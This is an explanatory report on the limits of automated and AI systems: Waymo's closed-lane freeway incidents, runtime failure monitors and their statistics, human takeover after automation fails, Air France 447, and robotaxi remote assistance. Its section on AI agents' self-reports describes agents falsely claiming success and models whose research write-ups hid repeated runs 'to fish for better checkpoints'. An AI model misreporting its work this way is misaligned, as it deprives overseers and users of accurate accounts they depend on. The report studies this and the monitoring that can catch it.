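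The same caution applies to a widely used measure of what AI agents can do. The evaluation group METR estimates each model's "time horizon", which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest horizon was about an hour. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (November 2026), METR reported horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. A company that gives a model with a 27-hour horizon a task of that length and kind should therefore expect it to fail about half the time.

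If we assume that the chance of failure is the same for every hour of work, requiring higher reliability shortens the 27 hours roughly as follows.

| Required success rate | Length of task |
|---|---|
| 50% | 27 hours |
| 80% | about 9 hours |
| 95% | about 2 hours |
| 99% | about 24 minutes |

Only the first row was measured. Real tasks of the same length differ in difficulty, and an agent may be almost certain to complete some and almost certain to fail at others. These limits may also soon be out of date. METR found that horizons on its tasks, which mostly involve software, double about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the 95 per cent figure would grow from 2 hours to 27 in a little over a year.

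### Waymo's vehicles in closed freeway lanes

In 2026 Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, twice suspended freeway rides because its vehicles had driven into construction zones. The vehicles had driven on California freeways for years before the company offered public rides there in November 2025, as Paoletto reported in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (2026), so inexperience with freeways does not explain these incidents.

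The first known cases occurred in Phoenix. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, lists one event on 11 April and five on 19 April, in each of which a vehicle drove past ramp closure signs into a planned construction zone. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved the vehicles' awareness of closures. On 18 May, seven vehicles in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled all 3,871 vehicles that could drive on freeways without a driver.

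Waymo said that in the Bay Area events its software had failed to recognise the construction zone, or had given too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. In the terms of ISO 21448, a failure to recognise the zone is insufficient performance. A wrong priority is closer to an insufficient specification, because the vehicle may have detected the closure and driven in anyway. Waymo joined the two explanations with "and/or", so it is unclear how often each applied. They need different tests, because a vehicle that recognises cones but drives between them to avoid something else would still pass a test of cone recognition.

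The June update addressed both possible causes. It improved recognition, gave construction zones a higher priority and made vehicles slow down when they detected that they might be in one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and let remote staff help more when a vehicle entered a zone. It began installing the software on 16 June and began to resume freeway operations on 25 June. Riders returned in late July, according to KFBK News Radio's *Waymo Resumes Freeway Operations After Software Fix* (2026).

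The update did not solve the problem. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) cites recall documents that list eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November. In the most prominent, on 5 November, three vehicles entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo vehicle on Highway 280 tried to pass police cars that were holding back traffic, and briefly drove onto the shoulder.

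On 11 November the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless vehicles on any freeway in the state. Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026) quotes the DMV's finding of an "imminent hazard to public safety" because the vehicles had repeatedly entered zones where people were working. The DMV added that this had happened despite earlier restrictions and corrective actions.

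Waymo replied that the construction-zone incidents on Highway 101 had caused no injuries or collisions, and said that it was working with officials to resume freeway driving. It also suspended freeway rides in its other markets (Phoenix, Miami and Austin). Later in November it recalled 4,488 vehicles, apparently its entire fleet, over the problem with closed lanes. It had no software fix yet, so the interim remedy was to stay off freeways. On the same day it filed another recall, for vehicles that did not stay stopped when police signalled by hand, a problem it had already fixed. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes a similar problem, in which vehicles stopped for school buses but set off again too early.

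From what has been reported, the November incursions into closed lanes were capability-limit failures. No part is known to have broken. Waymo had known since the spring that its vehicles could enter closed lanes, and it sent them back onto freeways believing that the update was good enough. The police incident is harder to classify. According to the recall report, the June update improved the response to emergency vehicles only when a Waymo vehicle detected that it might be in a construction zone, but police can hold back traffic anywhere. The classification depends on whether anyone at Waymo had analysed that manoeuvre.

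Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* that Waymo called the episodes "largely isolated incidents". They were few compared with its half a million trips a week, but of the 13 events in the spring, five occurred on one day and seven on another. Vehicles with the same software are likely to make the same mistake at the same closure, whereas if one human driver misreads a row of cones, the next will probably read it correctly.

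Potter also mentions Waymo's claim that its vehicles have 95 per cent fewer serious crashes than human drivers. None of the reported closed-lane incidents led to a collision, so they would not have affected that figure, and the claim and the DMV's finding can both be correct. A crash rate averaged over all driving gives little information about the danger to a road crew working in a closed lane.

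### Narrowing the operating domain

Withdrawing from freeways was Waymo's quickest remedy because it works even before anyone has found the cause. The company had responded in a similar way to the defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), in which its vehicles might slow down but not stop for a flooded lane on faster roads. According to NHTSA, Waymo tightened the weather limits on its service and updated its maps as an interim measure.

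A narrower domain helps only if the vehicle can stay inside it. A map shows where the freeways are, so a ban on freeways is easy to enforce. A ban on closed lanes alone would restrict driving much less, but a vehicle cannot avoid closures it does not detect. Information about planned closures would help in cases like those in Phoenix, but not when a crew moves its cones or the police slow the traffic without notice. Until the vehicles or a separate monitor can detect such situations reliably, Waymo has to give up all freeway driving to avoid a small and dangerous part of it.

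A company that needs an AI agent to be 95 per cent reliable could restrict it to tasks that would take a person two hours, but people often misjudge how long a task will take. A rule that the agent may draft payments but not send them is easier to enforce, because ordinary software can block the action.

Restrictions also have drawbacks. Riders whose routes would normally use a freeway may face longer trips (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). These trips then use streets with junctions and pedestrians, which may be more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that vehicles have one injury crash per 2 million miles on freeways and one per million miles on other streets. If a 10-mile freeway trip becomes a 12-mile trip on streets, a million trips would lead to 12 injury crashes instead of 5. The ban would reduce injury crashes overall only if it prevented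 more than seven that vehicles would have caused by driving into closures. A regulator might still prefer the ban, because a single vehicle at freeway speed could hit several members of a road crew who had no part in the trip.

The developer also loses experience with the condition it needs to learn about. Waymo plans to reduce this loss by continuing to test on freeways with a trained specialist in the car. The specialist makes testing safer, but if the specialist brakes before a closure, the developer has to work out, usually by simulation, whether the vehicle would have stopped by itself.

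The DMV will lift its ban only if Waymo presents evidence that its vehicles recognise and react safely to roadworks, emergency vehicles and other hazards in their operating domain. The experience of June suggests that this evidence should include tests at closures the engineers had not seen while they were writing the fix. These tests would be the most informative, because an update can correct a vehicle's behaviour at the closures where it went wrong and still fail at the next one.

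## Detecting in operation that a limit has been passed

A monitor that detects when a vehicle has passed one of its limits is harder to build than one that detects a dead camera, because no part has stopped working. When a vehicle overlooks a pedestrian in low sun, its cameras still produce a steady stream of images and its software still classifies the road as clear with high confidence. The monitor has to rely on indirect signs that this classification may be wrong.

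### What a monitor can observe

The table lists five such signs, with invented examples from the delivery vehicle's crossing.

| Sign | Example | How the software can be wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Input unlike the training data | The picture has far more glare than any in training | The training data included low sun, but the software still handles it badly |
| The model's own uncertainty | The software gives "road clear" a probability of only 55 per cent | It gives the wrong answer a probability of 99 per cent |
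| Disagreement between sensors or models | The radar reports an object where the camera shows empty road | Both miss the same object |
| A broken physical rule | A pedestrian appears to move 15 metres in a tenth of a second | The software misses the pedestrian in every picture |
| Lack of progress | The vehicle has waited at an empty crossing for two minutes | The vehicle drives on promptly when it should have waited |

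A monitor can also track a model's internal state. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026), guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA distinguishes between monitoring the input, the output and the "situation representation", the model's internal picture of the scene. An aircraft's landing software may receive a normal-looking picture and produce a confident estimate even though the internal features its estimates usually depend on are absent. The paper proposes discarding the estimate in that case.

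Some monitors look for more than one sign of failure. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes Sentinel, which checks whether a robot's successive plans are consistent. It also has an AI model answer questions about a video of the robot to determine whether the task is progressing. In *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*, Römer, Kobras and colleagues (2025) object that such video monitors are slow and raise an alarm only after the error is visible.

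### Distance scores

A monitor detects unusual inputs by scoring how unusual each one is and raising an alarm when the score passes a threshold. A common score is the Mahalanobis distance, one of six methods compared in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022). The distance measures how many standard deviations an input lies from the average of the training data, correcting for features that tend to vary together.

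Suppose a monitor describes each picture by two features, brightness and sharpness, which vary independently. In the training pictures, brightness averages 100 with a standard deviation of 20, and sharpness averages 50 with a standard deviation of 5. A new picture with brightness 140 and sharpness 35 is 2 standard deviations from the average in brightness and 3 in sharpness, so its combined distance is √(2² + 3²), or about 3.6. With a threshold of 3, the monitor raises an alarm. If both features follow a bell curve, about 1 per cent of ordinary pictures will also exceed the threshold. Real monitors typically use hundreds of features from inside the neural network.

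A simpler method records the range of each feature in the training data and flags anything outside it. Guérin and colleagues found that training images the network misclassified could make these ranges too wide, because they tended to be outliers. One of their networks misclassified 127 of its 50,000 training images. When they left such images out, the monitor caught 77 per cent of errors instead of 75, with hardly any more false alarms.

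### Conformal prediction

The threshold of 3 was arbitrary. Conformal prediction instead sets a threshold from successful runs. It guarantees a maximum rate of false alarms if those runs and later successful runs are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change their joint probability.

Suppose the developer records 99 successful trips, notes the highest monitor score on each, and uses the fifth-highest of these scores as the threshold. If the next successful trip takes place under the same mix of conditions, its highest score is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 trips. It therefore has a 5 per cent chance of being among the top five, and so of exceeding the threshold. This holds whatever the score measures and however its values are distributed.

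The developer needs enough successful runs to set the threshold. With only five, the highest available threshold is the highest of the five scores, and the next successful run has a 1 in 6 chance of exceeding it and causing a false alarm. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026), a study of robot monitors, had five successful runs on its real robot, too few for its target false-alarm rate of 10 per cent, so it reports no false-alarm rate for that robot.

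The guarantee covers only false alarms. A monitor that produced random numbers would also satisfy it but would be useless for detecting failures. Römer and colleagues explain that a similar guarantee for detection would require examples of failures, which can be dangerous to produce and too varied to collect.

The guarantee assumes exchangeability, which means that the new trip and the recorded ones were equally likely to occur in any order. If the developer recorded the trips in summer, the guarantee does not cover a trip in snow. The monitor may raise many more false alarms, or miss failures because snow lowers its score. This is a serious drawback for a monitor meant to detect changed conditions.

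### Rules and operating modes

A rule-based check needs no training data, because an engineer writes down a condition that must always hold. Beggs and Tucker (2014), in *Analogue-digital systems with modes of physical behaviour*, give the example of a driverless racing car that compares its speedometer with how quickly objects beside the track change position. If the two clearly disagree, the car slows down and pulls onto the grass.

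Rules can also apply to commands before the vehicle carries them out. The monitor in *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) predicts where a command would lead and rejects it if the result would be unacceptable. It rejects even a safe route if the vehicle would miss a required checkpoint. Engineers can inspect such rules easily, but a rule catches only the mistakes that break it. For example, a rule based on the laws of physics would not catch a vehicle's failure to notice a pedestrian.

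Beggs and Tucker also propose a test for situations the designers did not plan for. The designers divide the racing car's behaviour into modes, such as driving on a clear track, driving close to other cars and being off the track. The software regularly scores each mode from 0 to 1 for how well it describes the current situation, and the designers set a minimum score for an adequate description. If no mode reaches the minimum, the situation is probably one that nobody planned for. With a minimum of 0.5, for example, the delivery vehicle would probably be in an unplanned situation if the scores were 0.3 for "approaching a crossing", 0.2 for "open road" and 0.1 for "parked".

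The test also signals a problem if several modes reach the minimum but the designers had assumed that they could not all apply at once. In Beggs and Tucker's example, a military aircraft detects an unknown plane that could be hostile or civilian. The cause is a lack of data, so the software should seek more information. Meanwhile, it can act on the most likely mode under cautious orders, such as not firing missiles. If no mode fits, it can use the closest match with extra caution and alert people if the problem continues.

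Beggs and Tucker develop the theory without measuring error rates. The test works only if unplanned situations produce low or contradictory scores. When two people carry a wardrobe mirror over the crossing, the camera shows an empty road, so "open road" may score highly. The score would fall only if the designers had made it depend on whether the laser scanner received reflections from the road surface.

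### Unusual inputs and wrong outputs

Many monitors for neural networks detect out-of-distribution inputs, meaning inputs that do not come from the same distribution as the training data. Guérin and colleagues argue that monitors should instead detect inputs that the model gets wrong, which they call "out of model scope", because safety depends on whether the output is correct.

A model can be right about an unusual input and wrong about an ordinary one, so a monitor that flags unusual inputs can reject correct answers and miss errors. When Guérin and colleagues brightened test images by a factor of two, a network's accuracy fell from 93.7 to 80.4 per cent. A monitor that rejected all the brightened images would have discarded about four correct answers for every wrong one. If the delivery vehicle's training data included many pictures of low sun, the monitor will not flag another such picture,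 even if the software misses the pedestrian in it. Missed errors of this kind are especially relevant to capability-limit failures, which often happen in conditions that the developer knew about and collected data on.

To test the argument, Guérin and colleagues applied a hypothetical perfect detector, which flags every unusual image and no ordinary ones, to 54 combinations of image sets and networks. When the unusual images showed kinds of object the network had never learned, the detector typically still missed more than 7 per cent of the network's errors. It did worse when the unusual images were blurred, brightened or deliberately manipulated, and it also rejected many correct answers.

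A detector of unusual inputs can miss a much larger share of errors if such inputs are rare. Suppose that 1 input in 1,000 shows an unknown object, which the network always gets wrong, and that the network also gets 1 per cent of ordinary inputs wrong. In a million inputs, the network makes 1,000 errors on unknown objects and 9,990 on ordinary inputs. Even a perfect detector of unusual inputs would miss the errors on ordinary inputs, which are 91 per cent of the total.

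Later work supports the distinction. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on camera-based aircraft landing, accepts that unusual inputs are at best a rough guide to errors. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (2025) argues that many detectors do not even identify unusual inputs reliably, because they measure whether the model's internal features are atypical or its prediction has low confidence.

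Developers should therefore judge a monitor by how many wrong outputs it catches, as Guérin and colleagues recommend. They can do this only for conditions where they have test cases with known answers. No such cases exist for conditions that nobody has imagined, so detecting unusual inputs is still worthwhile despite its weaknesses.

### False alarms when failures are rare

Even an accurate monitor produces mostly false alarms if the failures it looks for are rare. Suppose that 1 decision in 10,000 is beyond the system's limit, and that a monitor catches 95 per cent of these but wrongly flags 1 per cent of the rest. (These numbers are illustrative.) A million decisions would give:

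- 95 true alarms
- 5 missed failures
- 9,999 false alarms.

Fewer than 1 alarm in 100 is genuine. If the vehicle makes ten decisions per second, a million decisions take about 28 hours, and the monitor raises an alarm every 10 seconds on average. For half of the alarms to be genuine, the monitor could flag only about 1 in 10,000 ordinary decisions.

Whether this is acceptable depends on how the system responds. Slowing slightly 10,000 times would be a nuisance, but braking to a halt on a motorway that many times would be dangerous.

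Designers can reduce false alarms by requiring two monitors to agree. If two monitors with these error rates made mistakes independently, they would agree on about 100 false alarms and 90 true ones. But real monitors may make the same mistakes, just as a shared cause can disable two sensors.

### Tests on robots and vehicles

Römer and colleagues tested two monitors together on robots performing three simulated tasks and two real ones, such as stacking blocks and folding a rope into a pretzel. One measured how unusual the robot's observations were. The other had the robot's software generate many possible next actions and measured how much they varied.

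| Condition for an alarm | Failed runs caught | Successful runs wrongly flagged | Average time of correct alarms, as a share of the maximum run length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both scores exceed a loose threshold | 91% | 35% | 30% |
| Both scores exceed a strict threshold | 72% | 16% | 47% |
| Either score exceeds a strict threshold | 98% | 82% | 8% |

Conformal prediction guarantees a false-alarm rate for the strict threshold when both scores must exceed it. The target rates ranged from 1 to 10 per cent, but the measured rate was 16 per cent. This is probably because Römer and colleagues deliberately changed the conditions in many test runs, for instance by using blocks of other sizes, so the guarantee did not apply to those runs.

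*SAFE* (2025) compares several signs of failure in robots that follow written instructions. Its main measure is the AUROC, which is the probability that a monitor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen failed run than to a randomly chosen successful one. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect monitor scores 1. These are the averages for simulated tasks that the monitors had not encountered before:

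| What the monitor uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| The model's uncertainty about its own output | 0.54–0.62 |
| How much the model's internal features differ from those in earlier runs | 0.58–0.74 |
| Disagreement between several possible actions | 0.62–0.71 |
| Inconsistency between successive plans | 0.65–0.74 |
| A detector trained on the internal features of successful and failed runs | 0.77–0.78 |

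Some methods did not work with every robot model, so the averages are not strictly comparable. Still, the model's own uncertainty was clearly a poor guide, and the best detector scored the wrong run higher more than a fifth of the time.

Results can be much worse when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE's method on a real robot arm with new objects, clutter and different lighting. They used the F1 score, which combines the share of failures caught with the share of alarms that are genuine. With one control model, the monitor scored 0.41, whereas raising an alarm on every run would have scored 0.73. Adding deliberately varied runs to the monitor's training and calibration raised its score to 0.54, still below the score for constant alarms. With another control model, the same change raised the score from 0.75 to 0.81, compared with 0.77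 for constant alarms. The comparison favours constant alarms because F1 does not count successful runs that correctly raise no alarm. The researchers acknowledge that their method does not restore the formal guarantee.

Another option is to keep adjusting the threshold during use. *Streaming Failure Forecasting* does this after each successful run. In simulation, its monitor wrongly flagged 8 to 9 per cent of successful runs, compared with 8 to 23 per cent for a fixed threshold, but its rate rose to between 19 and 37 per cent when several changes accumulated. In one test, adjusting the threshold after failed runs as well cut the share of failures caught from 94 to 29 per cent, presumably because the monitor came to treat failures as normal. The method therefore depends on knowing which runs succeeded. Success is easy to check when a robot stacks blocks, but harder to check when a vehicle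 fails to detect a pedestrian who happens to step back.

For vehicles, access to the model's internal features may be less useful than it seems. In *Auditing Latent-Space Monitors for Autonomous Driving*, Nikhil Advani (2026) tested monitors on software that draws road maps and software that plans a vehicle's path. Monitors that used internal features reached an AUROC of 0.780 for the maps and 0.868 for the paths, while monitors that used only ordinary inputs and outputs reached 0.825 and 0.924.

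The choice of threshold can also make results look better than they are. *SRP* (2026) tested failure warnings for three driving models on 220 simulated routes. Its main results use thresholds chosen on the evaluation data, but it also reports separate results for thresholds fixed beforehand. The results for fixed thresholds are a better guide to performance on the road, where the threshold has to be set before the failures happen.

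### Self-reports by AI agents

The easiest way to monitor an AI agent is to ask it whether it has succeeded, since it can describe its own work, but the answers have been unreliable in tests so far.

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) gave three models 100 difficult programming tasks. After each attempt, another agent built on the same model examined the proposed code and estimated the probability that it was correct.

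| Model | Average estimate | Actual success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 61% | 27% |

The estimates also barely distinguished good code from bad, with AUROCs between 0.51 and 0.58. Confidence usually fell as the agent worked, but it fell about as much in successful attempts as in failed ones. Asking the reviewing agent to look for bugs reduced the share of failed attempts that received a confident prediction of success from 72 to 45 per cent.

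Agreement between models was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. When the three models estimated their chances before starting, they agreed in 87 per cent of cases on whether the attempt would succeed, but only 13 per cent of these shared predictions were correct. Newer models may be better calibrated, but a developer would have to measure this before relying on their estimates.

Agents also report success when they have failed. Laksh Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations. An agent might, for example, tell a customer that a refund had gone through when the database had no record of it. Agents falsely claimed success in 45 per cent of failed airline cases and 47 per cent of failed retail cases. Coding agents that explicitly reported an outcome falsely claimed success in 76 per cent of failures, although these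 were older models.

None of the language models that Advani tried as judges of the customer-service conversations exceeded an AUROC of 0.65, even with the full task specification, because they tended to accept confident closing statements. A simple classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.83. In telecom cases, where the simulated customer could check the result independently, false claims made up only 3 per cent of failures. Advani cautions that one such setting is not enough to show that the independent check was the reason.

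A monitor can also score well without detecting anything useful. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) warns that a monitor may have learned only which tasks are hard, and may be unable to tell a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) notes that counting steps can perform as well as a real warning signal, because failed and successful attempts differ in length. Römer and colleagues found the same problem in robot monitors that add up scores over a whole run. A fair test compares attempts at the same task after the same number of steps.

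Such a test should also include early steps, because a warning is most useful while there is still time to act. *Last Step Matters* (2026) found that in long research tasks, an agent's uncertainty along the way was of limited use for predicting failure. Agents often abandon a line of search, so doubts about it may be irrelevant to the final answer.

The research group Epoch AI found misleading self-reports in a more demanding task. It gave two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 3,000 hours of GPU time each to invent a new way of training AI models (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It compared their results with those of a method that humans had recently invented and neither model had seen. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's gain, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

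Both models' write-ups made the results look better than this. The models had repeated nearly identical training runs, which gives a useless method more chances to score well by luck. Fable 5's report mentioned the repeats only in passing and only for some measurements, and GPT-5.6 Sol's left them out. Both also overstated how new their methods were. Owen and Bye say the write-ups "weren't directly untrue", so checking each sentence for accuracy would not have exposed the problem. They are unsure to what extent the misleading reporting was deliberate cheating or confusion.

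The models' working records show that both models had recognised that the repeats would inflate their scores. Fable 5 described its repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". A monitor that compared the number of training runs in the log with the number in the report could have detected the omission without judging the research itself.

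## Handing over to people when automation reaches its limit

A monitor's alarm is useful only if something can take over. In many systems that is a person, such as a pilot, a driver, or a remote employee who gives guidance to a driverless taxi. To take over well, people need recent practice and a good understanding of the situation, and automation tends to deprive them of both.

### Bainbridge's ironies

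The psychologist Bainbridge (1983) gave the classic statement of the problem in *Ironies of Automation*, which deals mainly with industrial plants and includes some examples from aircraft. Designers who think operators are unreliable try to replace them, but leave them the tasks that nobody knows how to automate. Operators end up with an arbitrary collection of duties, including the most difficult one, taking over when something goes wrong.

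Automation also deprives operators of the practice they need to take over. An experienced operator can bring a process to a new level smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots and makes it swing around the target. Bainbridge argued that a skilled operator who has only watched the controls for a long time may become a beginner again. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades without use. She suspected that the automated plants of her day relied on skills their staff had learnt by running plants manually, and that the next generation of operators would not have those skills.

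Even a skilled operator needs to know what the process is currently doing. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. Someone who has to act as soon as an alarm sounds must decide with very little information.

After about half an hour, people can no longer keep their attention on a display where hardly anything happens, so constant human monitoring is not a solution. An automatic alarm has to monitor the system instead, and somebody then has to notice if the alarm fails. Frequent false alarms make this worse. Automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can, which is why Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to "fail obviously".

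As automation becomes more reliable, people get less practice at taking over. Suppose a driver spends 300 hours a year in a car that hands over control once every 10 hours, or 30 times a year. If the system becomes 100 times as reliable, the driver takes over about once every three years. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training.

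Later research suggests that she was more right about knowledge than about manual skill. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots had mostly kept their hand-eye skills through years of automated flying, but they had more trouble with the thinking that manual flight requires, such as keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display.

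### Does more automation make failures worse?

Bainbridge's argument suggests that people cope worse with a failure when the automation had been doing more of the work. Researchers call this the lumberjack effect, because taller trees fall harder. The main evidence is a meta-analysis of 18 experiments that compared degrees of automation, from systems that only gather information to systems that choose an action and carry it out. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues summarise and defend the meta-analysis in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

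A higher degree of automation went with better performance and less workload while the automation worked, but with worse performance when it failed. The average correlation with performance was 0.51 in routine operation and −0.34 after a failure, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 or −1 a perfect one. Only nine of the experiments measured performance after a failure, and five of them found a decline. The effect seemed strongest when the automation went from analysing information to selecting the action, though few studies compared the two.

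Most of these experiments used students. In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings* (2020), Jamieson and Skraaning tested the effect on expert operators in a full-scope nuclear plant simulator. (They also wrote the taxonomy of automation failures that Endsley criticised.) The operators worked either manually or with one of three degrees of help from a computerised procedure system. When a valve failed to close, crews with more automation did no worse, and on one measure were more aware of the situation. Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the lumberjack model had little to offer designers of complex systems.

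Wickens and colleagues objected that the valve had failed, not the automation. An assistant that still works may well help a crew deal with a stuck valve, regardless of what would happen if the assistant gave wrong advice. They added that eight crews in each condition may have been too few to reveal a difference, that the study did not measure routine performance, and that the operators' own ratings suggested a lumberjack effect. Jamieson and Skraaning have doubts about the meta-analysis because it reduced each experiment to a ranking based on which differences were statistically significant.

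The objection about the valve is convincing. The nuclear study is evidence that automation can help experts deal with a plant fault, but it does not show how they would cope when the automation itself fails. Wickens and colleagues accept that the size of the effect in real workplaces is still unsettled.

### How long people need to regain control

Most experiments on takeover times use driving simulators. The car drives itself until it asks the driver to take over, and the researchers measure the time until the driver steers or brakes. Zhang and colleagues combined 129 such studies in *Determinants of Take-Over Time From Automated Driving* (2019) and found an average of about 2.7 seconds. Drivers took longer if they were holding a device or doing something else that made them look away from the road. They were quicker in urgent situations and when they had already practised a takeover in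 the same experiment.

The median takeover time may be a poor guide to how much warning a car should give, because half of drivers need longer. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over at 70 mph when there was no emergency. The median was about 4.6 seconds for drivers with nothing else to do and 6.1 seconds for those who were reading, but individual times ranged from 1.9 to 25.7 seconds. At that speed, the slowest driver would have covered about 800 metres before taking over.

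Drivers can take hold of the controls before they are ready to drive well. Gold and colleagues (2013), in *"Take over!"*, gave drivers either 5 or 7 seconds' warning of an obstacle. Those with 5 seconds reacted sooner but generally made worse decisions. In *Transition to Manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed 35 to 40 seconds to steer steadily again, during which a car at 70 mph travels more than a kilometre.

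Casner and colleagues tested 18 airline pilots in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events* (2013). The pilots responded consistently to a stall or an engine failure when it occurred as in their training sessions, but their responses varied much more when the same event came as a surprise. A pilot's record in scheduled tests is therefore a poor guide to how they will handle a handover that comes without warning.

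### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009 an Air France Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris crashed into the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. According to the final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigation bureau, ice crystals had blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The computers detected inconsistent speed readings, and the autopilot disconnected.

This was an expected failure. Other crews had experienced blocked probes and landed safely, Air France had begun preparing to replace the probes, and pilots had a procedure for unreliable airspeed. They were supposed to set a known combination of pitch and engine thrust, which keeps the aircraft flying safely without a speed reading. The automation detected the bad data and stopped relying on it, as intended, and the crew then needed to take over.

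The co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed from 35,000 feet to about 38,000, lost speed and stalled. The faulty readings lasted only about a minute, but the crew never carried out the procedure and did not recognise the stall. A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, then stopped because the measured speed was so low that the computers treated it as invalid. When the co-pilot correctly lowered the nose, the speed became valid again and the warning returned. The aircraft hit the water less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected.

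Much of this fits Bainbridge's argument. The BEA found that the co-pilots had not been trained to fly manually at high altitude or to use the airspeed procedure there. The captain had been resting and returned to the cockpit about a minute and a half after the disconnection, so he had to work out what was happening from instruments that made little sense to him. As on the 737 MAX, the planned response assumed the crew would quickly recognise one familiar problem. The planners had expected the fault but misjudged the limits of the crew's ability to take over.

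### Remote assistance

Robotaxis have no driver to take over, so companies employ people to help remotely. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) explains that the company's helpers do not watch the vehicles continuously. When a vehicle's software is uncertain, it sends a question, and a helper replies with advice that the vehicle can use or reject. In February 2026, about 70 helpers were on duty worldwide at any time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. The typical one-way delay between a vehicle and a helper was 150 milliseconds for helpers in the United States and 250 milliseconds for those abroad.

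Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University, argues in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* that robotaxis currently depend on help from people to be safe. Koopman sets four conditions for this help to work.

1. The vehicle knows when to ask. This is hard because machine-learning software tends to be overconfident in unfamiliar situations. A delivery vehicle that has classified a road in low sun as clear has no reason to ask anyone.
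2. The helper understands the scene. A live picture may not be enough if the vehicle passed a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back.
3. The helper has the time and the means to act. Understanding a complicated scene may take tens of seconds or longer, and company rules may prevent the helper from moving the vehicle.
4. The helper seldom makes mistakes, because the vehicle often cannot detect them.

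A case in Austin, Texas, shows why the fourth condition matters. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US transport accident investigator, describes a Waymo vehicle that stopped on 12 January 2026 for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop arms extended. The software sent a helper in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The helper answered "No", and the vehicle drove past the bus. Five other vehicles also passed it, and nobody crashed. The software had stopped the vehicle correctly and sent the right question, so in this case the fallback made the outcome worse.

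*Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office based on letters from seven companies, notes that all seven said their vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but the Austin case is a counterexample. None would disclose how often their vehicles need help, so outsiders cannot judge whether a company has enough helpers.

### The San Francisco power outage

On Saturday 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo had designed its vehicles to treat dark signals as four-way stops, where drivers take turns. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* reports that the vehicles crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Sometimes, however, a vehicle sent a human helper a request to confirm that it was safe to proceed, and waited for the answer.

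The timeline below combines two filings with the state regulator, one by Waymo (2026) and the other the city's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026).

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:00 pm | The first signals go dark, and Waymo's vehicles cross them without notable problems |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters arrive at the substation and have to move a Waymo vehicle that is blocking traffic |
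| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to recall vehicles because its own facilities are losing power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation far exceed the usual number, and helpers take longer to answer |
| 5:14 pm | An ambulance sets out; a stopped Waymo vehicle delays it by 40 minutes |
| 5:43 pm | A dispatcher asks Waymo to remove a vehicle that is blocking a fire crew, and is still on hold ten minutes later |
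| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6 to 8 pm | The city receives the most reports of problems with driverless vehicles |

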